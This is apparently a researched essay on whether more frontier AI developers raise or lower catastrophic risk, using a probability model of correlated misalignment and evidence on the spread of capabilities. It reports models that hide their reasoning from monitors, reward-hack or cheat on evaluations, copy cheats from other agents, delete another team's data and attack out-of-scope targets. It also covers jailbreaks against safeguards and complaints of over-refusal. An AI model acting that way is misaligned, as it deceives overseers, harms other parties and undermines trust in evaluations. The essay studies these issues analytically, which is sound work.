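Credit rating agencies are closer to the question about frontier developers, since the number of major competitors rose from two to three when Fitch grew to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies, and they want high ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch gained more or less market share between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. The average rise was less than one step on the rating scale.

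Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this in 2015. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries, so the effect may have been smaller than it seemed or absent. In 2014, Han Xia studied a different kind of competitor, Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, who want accurate ratings. Standard & Poor's ratings of a company improved after Egan-Jones began to cover it.

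Competition improved safety in English hospitals. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose between hospitals, and the National Health Service paid a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many nearby alternatives to hospitals with few, before and after the reform. A 10 per cent fall in market concentration was associated with a fall of about 2.9 per cent in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, and costs didn't rise. Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so their death rate is a measure of general quality that a hospital can't easily improve by attracting healthier patients.

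An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s the buyers were mostly local health authorities, which negotiated over price and could see waiting times but not death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in 2008 that competition in those years shortened waits but increased deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals neglected the results that buyers couldn't see. The fixed price after 2006 probably also helped the later reform, because hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less. But it can't be the whole explanation, since New York's garages also had limited prices and competed by being less strict.

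More competitors seem likely to improve safety if buyers can recognise it and want it, and to worsen it if buyers can't recognise it or if other people suffer most of the harm.

### What buyers of AI can see and want

"Safety" covers several things in AI, and customers' interest in them differs.

| Kind of safety | Can customers see it? | Do they want it? | Likely effect of more rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
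| Doing a task without lying, cheating or destroying data | Often, though sometimes too late | Yes | Better |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Yes | Less so when it blocks their own work | Worse |
| Keeping unreleased models under control | Hardly at all | Yes, but others would bear most of the harm | Worse |

Refusals are the closest parallel to the emissions tests. Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September partly in response to complaints that they refused too much, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A model can refuse fewer harmless requests without becoming dangerous, but customers complain about wrongful refusals much more often than about answers the model should have refused to give.

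In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department objected openly, cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks (Axios, 2026, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). If Anthropic had been the only developer, the department would have had to accept the limits, do without the technology or force the company to give way. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but having a second supplier clearly made it easier for the department to reject Anthropic's terms.

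The public reacted differently, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares also rose in November when it delayed its next model for safety reasons. This suggests that some customers and investors will reward caution that they hear about. The evidence is weak because downloads can rise after any publicity, and investors may have reacted mainly to reports that the next model was very powerful.

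Developers have a strong financial incentive to move quickly. They will have to earn a profit on trillions of dollars of investment, and customers can switch to cheaper open-weight models, as Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*. Safety is also getting harder to assess. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a developer's own staff can't tell whether a model is under control, its customers can't either.

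Amodei's examples are mostly about hiring, perhaps because recruits can learn more about a company than customers can. A researcher can ask former colleagues how the company behaves and can refuse to work there. This pressure may weaken as AI takes over more of the research and companies need fewer researchers.

Outside evaluators could show customers more, provided they don't end up like the rating agencies. Developers now choose which evaluators get access, and Mills reports concern that some evaluators have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) let some factories keep choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. The assigned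 auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

A fourth or fifth AI company that needs public money has to win customers quickly, and the easiest way may be to release a model sooner or make it refuse less. But a government that pays for the company's chips becomes one of its most important customers, and it can require outside evaluation of the company's models, including unreleased ones, as a condition of the money. If the government chose the evaluators itself and published their results, the company would have at least one customer that could tell how safe its models were and had a reason to pay for safety.

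## Whether another developer adds more checks than chances of failure

A fifth company could accept every evaluation the government asks for and still build a misaligned system. It could also build a model that detects misalignment in another company's system. Adding a developer brings both possibilities, so it makes sense to assess them together.

### A simple model of both effects

Suppose each of n developers builds one AI system, and each system has a probability p of being flawed, meaning misaligned badly enough to cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it. The developers train on similar data with similar methods, so their flaws will tend to coincide. The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how strongly. With probability ρ, a single draw decides for everyone, and the systems are either all flawed or all sound. With probability 1 − ρ, each system gets its own draw. This gives

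P(at least one flawed) = ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)^n)

P(all flawed) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p^n

The values p = 10 per cent and ρ = 0.6 are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either for frontier systems.

| Developers | At least one flawed | All flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 24.7% | 6.0% |

A second developer makes it much less likely that every system is flawed, but further developers hardly change this, because they can't reduce the 6 per cent chance of a flaw that everyone shares. Each additional developer also raises the chance that at least one system is flawed.

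Which of the two matters more depends on what a sound system can do about a flawed one. Let w be the chance that a flawed system causes a catastrophe even though a sound one exists. If catastrophe is certain when every system is flawed, then

risk = (1 − w) × P(all flawed) + w × P(at least one flawed)

Davidson's suggestion that one good developer can save the rest corresponds to w = 0, and the fear that one bad developer ruins things for everyone corresponds to w = 1.

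A second developer raises the chance of at least one flawed system by (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) and lowers the chance that all are flawed by the same amount. It therefore reduces the risk if w is below 50 per cent and increases it if w is above. The value of ρ affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Later developers have to pass a stricter test. Going from n developers to n + 1 helps only if

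w/(1 − w) < (p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

If p is 10 per cent, a third developer helps only if w is below 10 per cent, and a fourth helps only if w is below about 1.2 per cent. Going from two to four in one step helps only if w is below about 6 per cent, whatever ρ is.

These limits loosen when flaws are common. If p is 30 per cent, going from two developers to four helps as long as w is below about 25 per cent, because with only two, quite often neither would have a sound system. This is awkward for people who want fewer developers because they think alignment is hard, since extra developers are most useful in this model when p is high.

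### How much racing cancels the benefit

When w is 25 per cent, the risk is 10 per cent with one developer, 8.2 per cent with two, 8.7 per cent with three and 9.4 per cent with four. The second developer lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points, and the third and fourth together raise it by 1.2.

These figures assume that p stays at 10 per cent. If competition leads developers to skip precautions, as the models of the race predict, p will rise for all of them. A rise to about 12 per cent is enough to make two developers as dangerous as one. With four developers, 10.6 per cent is enough.

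The value of ρ matters a great deal here, because it determines how much racing a second developer can cause before it does more harm than good. Again with w at 25 per cent:

| ρ | Risk with two developers, p = 10% | Value of p at which two are no safer than one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 17.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.6% | 10.5% |

Two companies that adapt the same base model would have a higher ρ than two that pretrain separately, because variants inherit many of their base model's flaws, but they would not add to a race to pretrain. If ρ for the variants is 0.8 and p stays at 10 per cent, the risk is 9.1 per cent. Adding a second developer that pretrains separately, with ρ at 0.6, gives a lower risk only if p stays below about 11.1 per cent despite racing. With these made-up numbers, the better option depends on whether racing raises p by more than about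 one percentage point, a difference far too small for anyone to measure.

Treating w as fixed probably makes additional developers look worse than they are. When four developers draw independently and end up with a mix of flawed and sound systems, one flawed system faces three sound ones about 85 per cent of the time. If w fell from 25 per cent with two developers to less than 16 per cent with four, four would be safer than two.

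Catastrophe is also not certain when every system is flawed. If it follows only half the time, the limits on w halve, and a second developer helps only if w is below 25 per cent.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Several research groups have measured how often models from different companies err together. These measurements are the nearest thing we have to evidence about ρ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

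Sharing a developer raised the models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models were also more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they had different developers and architectures. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly known link. A government counting owners would presumably have treated the two as independent.

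The same researchers also ran a simulation that varied the number of firms, up to 20. Each firm chose a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms' rankings were unrelated, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20 per cent got none, roughly what five or six unrelated rankings would produce. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because some applicants are unsuitable and some firms will have picked the same model, but the 20 firms' choices were still much less varied than their number suggests.

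*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that corresponds more closely to ρ. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will be right together or wrong together on 82 per cent of questions. Two models with the same accuracy that match on 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, score 0.5 in the basic version of the measure. When the two models are equally accurate, this score equals ρ. The full version also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and allows for how confident each model is.

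Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions seemed to explain little of this, and an unusual architecture did not clearly make a model's mistakes more distinctive. If the trend has continued, frontier developers' models make more similar mistakes than an average pair of models does, which makes them less useful for checking one another.

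When nine models marked other models' written answers, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and one of Meta's Llama models 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, and the stronger models improved more when the weaker ones made different mistakes from their own.

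Most of these models are now old, and there is less evidence on current ones. Models' failures overlapped on FinGREAT, and adding a reviewer from a second company improved results in Song's experiment. These findings suggest that a second developer's model catches some things that the first misses, but far fewer than an unrelated model would.

### Why shared mistakes are weak evidence of shared misalignment

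A wrong answer to an exam question is a different kind of failure from a goal the developer did not intend, so these figures can't go straight into the formulas.

Researchers can compare two models on 14,000 questions, but each developer's current system is either misaligned or not, and nobody can tell which. Six developers would give only six data points, far too few to estimate a correlation even if someone knew all of them.

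Exam results may also exaggerate how alike the models are. If the answer key for a question is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. This would make more accurate models look more alike in their errors, which is the trend that both groups of researchers found. Misalignment probably depends more on what developers reward during training than on general knowledge, and those rewards could differ more between companies.

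On the other hand, developers may share the most important cause of misalignment. They all use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can mark automatically. This training rewards models for fooling the marking software, so every developer could end up with models that prefer passing a test to doing the work. In that case, ρ for misalignment could be higher than exam results suggest.

Finally, catching a misaligned system takes more than ability. Two models with very different gaps in their knowledge could both have learned to hide what they are doing. A model might also notice another's misbehaviour and not report it.

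### How much misbehaviour differs between developers

Reward hacking is a closer proxy for misalignment than exam mistakes are. It means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents reward hack, in which twenty models each attempted 25 ordinary-looking tasks several times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

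| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXSI (formerly SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

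The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 extends from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The large differences seem real, and some of the largest are between models from the same developer. Google's newer models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a developer's rate can change quickly.

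These rates don't estimate p, because an agent that cuts a corner on a routine task isn't necessarily a danger to the world. The ranking also depends on the test. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

If p varies anywhere near this much, the simple model's assumption that developers are equal is a serious weakness. Suppose one developer has a 10 per cent chance of building a flawed system, a second joins with a 20 per cent chance, and their flaws are unrelated. The newcomer reduces the risk only if w is below 31 per cent. If the newcomer's chance is 5 per cent, it reduces the risk as long as w is below 68 per cent. For a government considering support for a struggling company, the behaviour of that company's models would therefore matter at least as much as the number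 of its rivals.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, also looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that a developer's training methods matter a lot. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer.

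*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking exercises. All but one model cheated, and 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. Detailed warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

This doesn't settle the value of ρ, because if nearly every system has a given flaw, both systems in most pairs will have it, whether or not the flaws have a common cause. The variety AISI found is more encouraging for checking than the rates are, because a model that tends to search for answers online might still be a good monitor for one that tends to break into the testing software.

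A model's record on one test may not carry over to another, even within one model family. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), OpenAI's September model attacked targets outside a simulated exercise more often than two of the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the target relies on. The outside targets were also simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks. Two months later, the next version of the model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test.

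### Bad habits that spread between agents

In the simple model, whether a system is sound or flawed is settled when its developer finishes it. But agents increasingly work together and see one another's output, so a system that behaves well alone may behave badly around other agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it and only forbidden tricks would pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw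 only honest work.

Vaid found the same effect in every OpenAI model in the study and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The set-up may partly explain this difference, since in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

If agents from different developers work together, this kind of contact could raise ρ after release. The developers' models would start out different, but a trick that worked for one agent would spread to the others. A checker alone may not prevent this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the record afterwards cheated anyway. They presumably learned the method from the record, even though it included the rejection.

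The habit of cheating can also carry over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the shared record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose record had been empty both times. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. The underlying models never changed, so the habit probably depends on what is in an agent's conversation rather than on a lasting new goal.

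Vaid's experiments also offer some support for the idea that w falls as the number of sound systems grows. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. After one honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. In the networks, cheating reached 30 per cent after three rounds when the 64 honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82 per cent of agents still cheating after one warning. Every agent in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model, so it is unknown whether a mixture of developers' models would do better.

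### Attack, defence and the size of the lead

A warning is of little use against a system that can disable its opponents, and w then depends more on timing. In one example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the second system is months behind the first, attacks and defences take days, and the first system ends up alone at least 92 per cent of the time.

Suppose two developers are equally fast, but one has a flawed system and the other a sound one, and a catastrophe happens only if the flawed system comes first and disables the sound one. The flawed system comes first half the time, so w is about 46 per cent. This is only just under the 50 per cent limit, so the second developer provides almost no protection. By the same reasoning, w is close to zero when attacks take much longer to prepare than defences and the lag is short.

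Carelessness could raise w above the limit. A developer that skips its checks moves faster and is also more likely to end up with a flawed system, so flawed systems may come first more than half the time. In this example, w exceeds 50 per cent if flawed systems come first more than about 54 per cent of the time.

If only the leading system can cause a catastrophe, adding equally fast developers does not by itself raise the risk, because there is still one leader and its chance of being flawed is still p. In this example, the risk is about 9.7 per cent with either two developers or four. Apart from racing, more developers raise the risk only if a system that isn't in the lead can also do terrible damage. Some trailing systems already do lesser damage. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra links to accounts of incidents at several organisations, including one in which a Meta model reportedly hacked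 another company during testing, when Meta was not leading the field.

Recent hacking tests suggest that a short lead can matter a great deal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with good security and no deliberate way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical problem stopped its last attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was already testing in July, failed every time.

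Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from never breaking in to breaking in every time. A developer seven months behind, Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for Chinese models, might have had no model that could find the same weaknesses in time to fix them first. But the test measured only attack, because nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Defenders can also buy access to a model instead of building one, though this helps much less if that model is the flawed one.

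### When the most optimistic developer decides

Adding developers can increase risk even if every system does what its developer intends and nobody is racing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group of agents who can each take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a powerful model. All want what is best for everyone, but they make different mistakes in judging the consequences. If each follows its own judgement, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent thinks it worthwhile, so harmful actions happen too often.

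For example, suppose releasing a certain model would do one unit of net harm, and each developer estimates the effect with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is one unit. A single developer would wrongly expect a benefit about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 29 per cent with two developers, 50 per cent with four and 65 per cent with six.

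Similarity between developers reduces this danger, but it also makes them worse at checking one another. If four developers shared a single judgement 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a harmful release would be 29 per cent instead of 50. The differences in data, methods and outlook that help one company notice another's mistake also make it more likely that one of them will badly misjudge a release.

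Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage agents from acting alone in such cases. Critics question both the problem and the remedy. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the related winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item at less. A bidder who knows this can bid lower. Similarly, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that rational agents who account for their own fallibility largely escape the problem.

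For an AI company, this would mean treating its rivals' restraint as evidence that a release is dangerous. That is hard when rivals keep their reasons and unreleased models secret. A company may also see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle. AI developers can also act alone in useful ways. If four of them found the same flaw in a competitor's model, and each had a 16 per cent chance of publishing it, there would be a 50 per cent chance that the public found out.

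A pause, by contrast, works only if every developer joins it. If each developer independently has an 84 per cent chance of agreeing to pause, all of them will agree 71 per cent of the time when there are two developers, half the time when there are four, and about 35 per cent of the time when there are six.

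## Whether more developers spread dangerous capabilities faster

A single developer can end the containment of a dangerous capability for everyone, just as it can end a pause. Suppose each of five developers has a 5 per cent chance every year of a serious leak, such as the theft of its best model. If the leaks are unrelated, the chance of at least one in a given year is 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if there were only one developer.

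That calculation assumes that a single project would be exactly as hard to steal from as each of the five companies. Capabilities also spread in ways other than theft, and these depend on the number of developers to very different degrees.

| How a capability spreads | What it mainly grows with |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights (its parameters) | The number of developers and their total size |
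| Open-weight release | Neither, unless a newcomer is willing to publish its weights |
| Distillation through paid access | The number of sellers, but only slightly after the first |
| Staff moving between companies | The number of employers and the total number of staff |
| Published methods | The total number of researchers who are free to publish |
| Weak safeguards at one seller | The number of sellers |

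### Stealing the weights

Hadshar and Davidson's paper for Forethought distinguishes between security weak points that increase with the number of projects and those that increase with their total size. Each company runs its own security systems, any of which can fail. Thieves can also get in through people and buildings, most of which would remain after a merger. If a single project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it could have more weak points than all of them combined.

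A single project would have more money for security than any one company, and probably the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign governments might attack it harder than they attack any company today, and might start before its defences were ready. In the example, replacing all five companies with one project would still make a leak less likely unless such attacks raised the project's yearly risk from 5 per cent to more than 23 per cent.

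The 23 per cent figure counts every leak as equally serious. With five companies, the chance that a thief gets the best model is 5 per cent a year, the same as with one project. The other models a thief could steal may be months behind. The additional risk from having five companies therefore matters most when their models are nearly equal, as the top two companies' models are now.

The leaks may also be linked. Several developers rent computing power from the same suppliers, so one break-in could expose more than one of them. If so, years with at least one leak would be less common than the simple sum implies, but more developers would tend to leak in those years.

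Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and they don't know which effect is larger. They expect merging projects to protect better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal from a well-defended project. They also think separate companies might have a huge financial incentive to meet any security standard the government set.

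### Releases, copies and departures

Dangerous capabilities can spread without theft when a developer publishes a model's weights. If four developers keep their weights private, a fifth adds to this kind of spread only if it publishes its own, but doing so can undo the others' caution. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that has released a model's weights can't monitor how people use the model, ban anyone or take it back, and users can remove its safeguards.

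A release also lets other people improve the model. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Z.ai writes on its page for the newer model, *GLM-5.3*, that both use the same base model and that every gain came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai writes that this ability developed faster than it expected. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights and enough computing power and skill could presumably have made similar progress. Limiting pretraining to a few base models therefore wouldn't contain a capability that developers can add later to a model that is already public.

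Distillation requires only access to a model's answers. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House described "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns" and argued that the resulting models only appear to match the originals, on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, notes that Anthropic has also accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Lebovic thinks the White House's description was accurate until a few months earlier, and cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The Decoder, however, suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Perhaps a model can't learn much about hacking from a teacher that refuses to help with it.

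A company that wants to distil a frontier model, by training its own model on the outputs, needs access to only one good model. A fifth company selling access therefore adds much less proliferation risk than the first, unless it is worse at detecting distillation or answers requests the others refuse. Restricting access to a model also protects it from distillation, but this does less to limit the spread of capabilities once another company sells a comparable model to the public.

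Staff take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, even if they leave the model weights behind. More companies give them more places to go. Mergers remove some of those places, but they may also put researchers out of work, some of whom could join a foreign developer.

The spread of published methods depends less on the number of companies. One paper can help every developer, and companies in close competition often keep their best methods secret. A company that is behind may gain more from openness, because publishing attracts staff and attention. Even Z.ai's brief statement that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from later training shows competitors where to look for similar improvements.

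### The seller with the weakest safeguards

Someone who wants help with a crime can try every developer's model and use whichever refuses least. Each new developer therefore gives them another chance of finding weak safeguards.

The strength of safeguards can vary greatly between developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheap Chinese models erode their commercial edge. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that the safeguards on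 earlier open-weight models barely interfered with its tests.

Safeguards can also vary within one company. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. A company's newest model may therefore make the company look more careful than it is, if it still sells older models that are capable enough to do harm.

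### How soon others caught up with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted defenders access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model, and the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws.

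OpenAI was close behind. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two companies' models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. An updated version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, succeeded in 3 of 10. Only Mythos Preview completed a second network. AISI mentions no third company whose model had completed either network.

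By late June, OpenAI had a more capable and more permissive specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. It beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). So Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival lasted weeks. But OpenAI did not publish its model's weights, and a second company can match a capability without making it available to everyone.

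Z.ai made a comparable capability widely available. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and let selected security partners use it first. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws, but lower than both on a test of turning flaws into attacks.

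Researchers disagree on whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues treat the two as comparable. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) combine several hacking tests into an index, which places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If they count back from GLM-5.3's release, those models came out before Mythos Preview.

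### The lag of open-weight models

AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, have also compared open-weight models with older closed ones.

| Open-weight model | Closed model or models it matched | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, on short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
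| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, in overall ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The best closed models, in hacking | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

AISI had measured a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed. Lyptus Research separately estimated the lag at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

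It's less clear whether hacking ability spreads faster than ability in general. CAISI agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which would mean a shorter lag in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer one. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average overall gap in 2026 at roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Their four-month estimate of the overall lag is shorter than Lee and Barry's estimate for hacking.

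A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can complete tasks roughly 35% to 55% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, and AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

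Open-weight models are cheaper, though, which partly makes up for being behind. One long attempt on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would benefit from private AI agents at many stages of an attack, not just the hardest one. They may find a weaker model that nobody can monitor more useful than a stronger one they can't get.

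The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's best-defended network date from September and November. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, one could match the September model between January and April 2027. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' models in future, which could show whether the lag has held.

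### Whether spread helps defenders as much as attackers

Z.ai presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offers to scan the code of free software projects. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also argues that small security teams should have such tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them.

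An incident from the summer supports this. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The incident also favours having several developers, because a defender blocked by one company's safeguards can turn to another company's model.

However, defenders don't automatically benefit as much as attackers. They have to find a flaw, write a fix and get it onto people's machines, while an attacker can strike at any time before the fix is installed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

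Events since GLM-5.3's release have been bad but not disastrous. So many serious flaws were found in widely used software in October that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, but is nervous about it and now expects a period of expensive and difficult repairs.

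The autumn is a poor test of that claim, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws for almost five months when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before those fixes. It is also hard to tell how many of October's flaws were found because attackers had GLM-5.3 and how many because defenders were searching harder.

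### Using the delay to prepare

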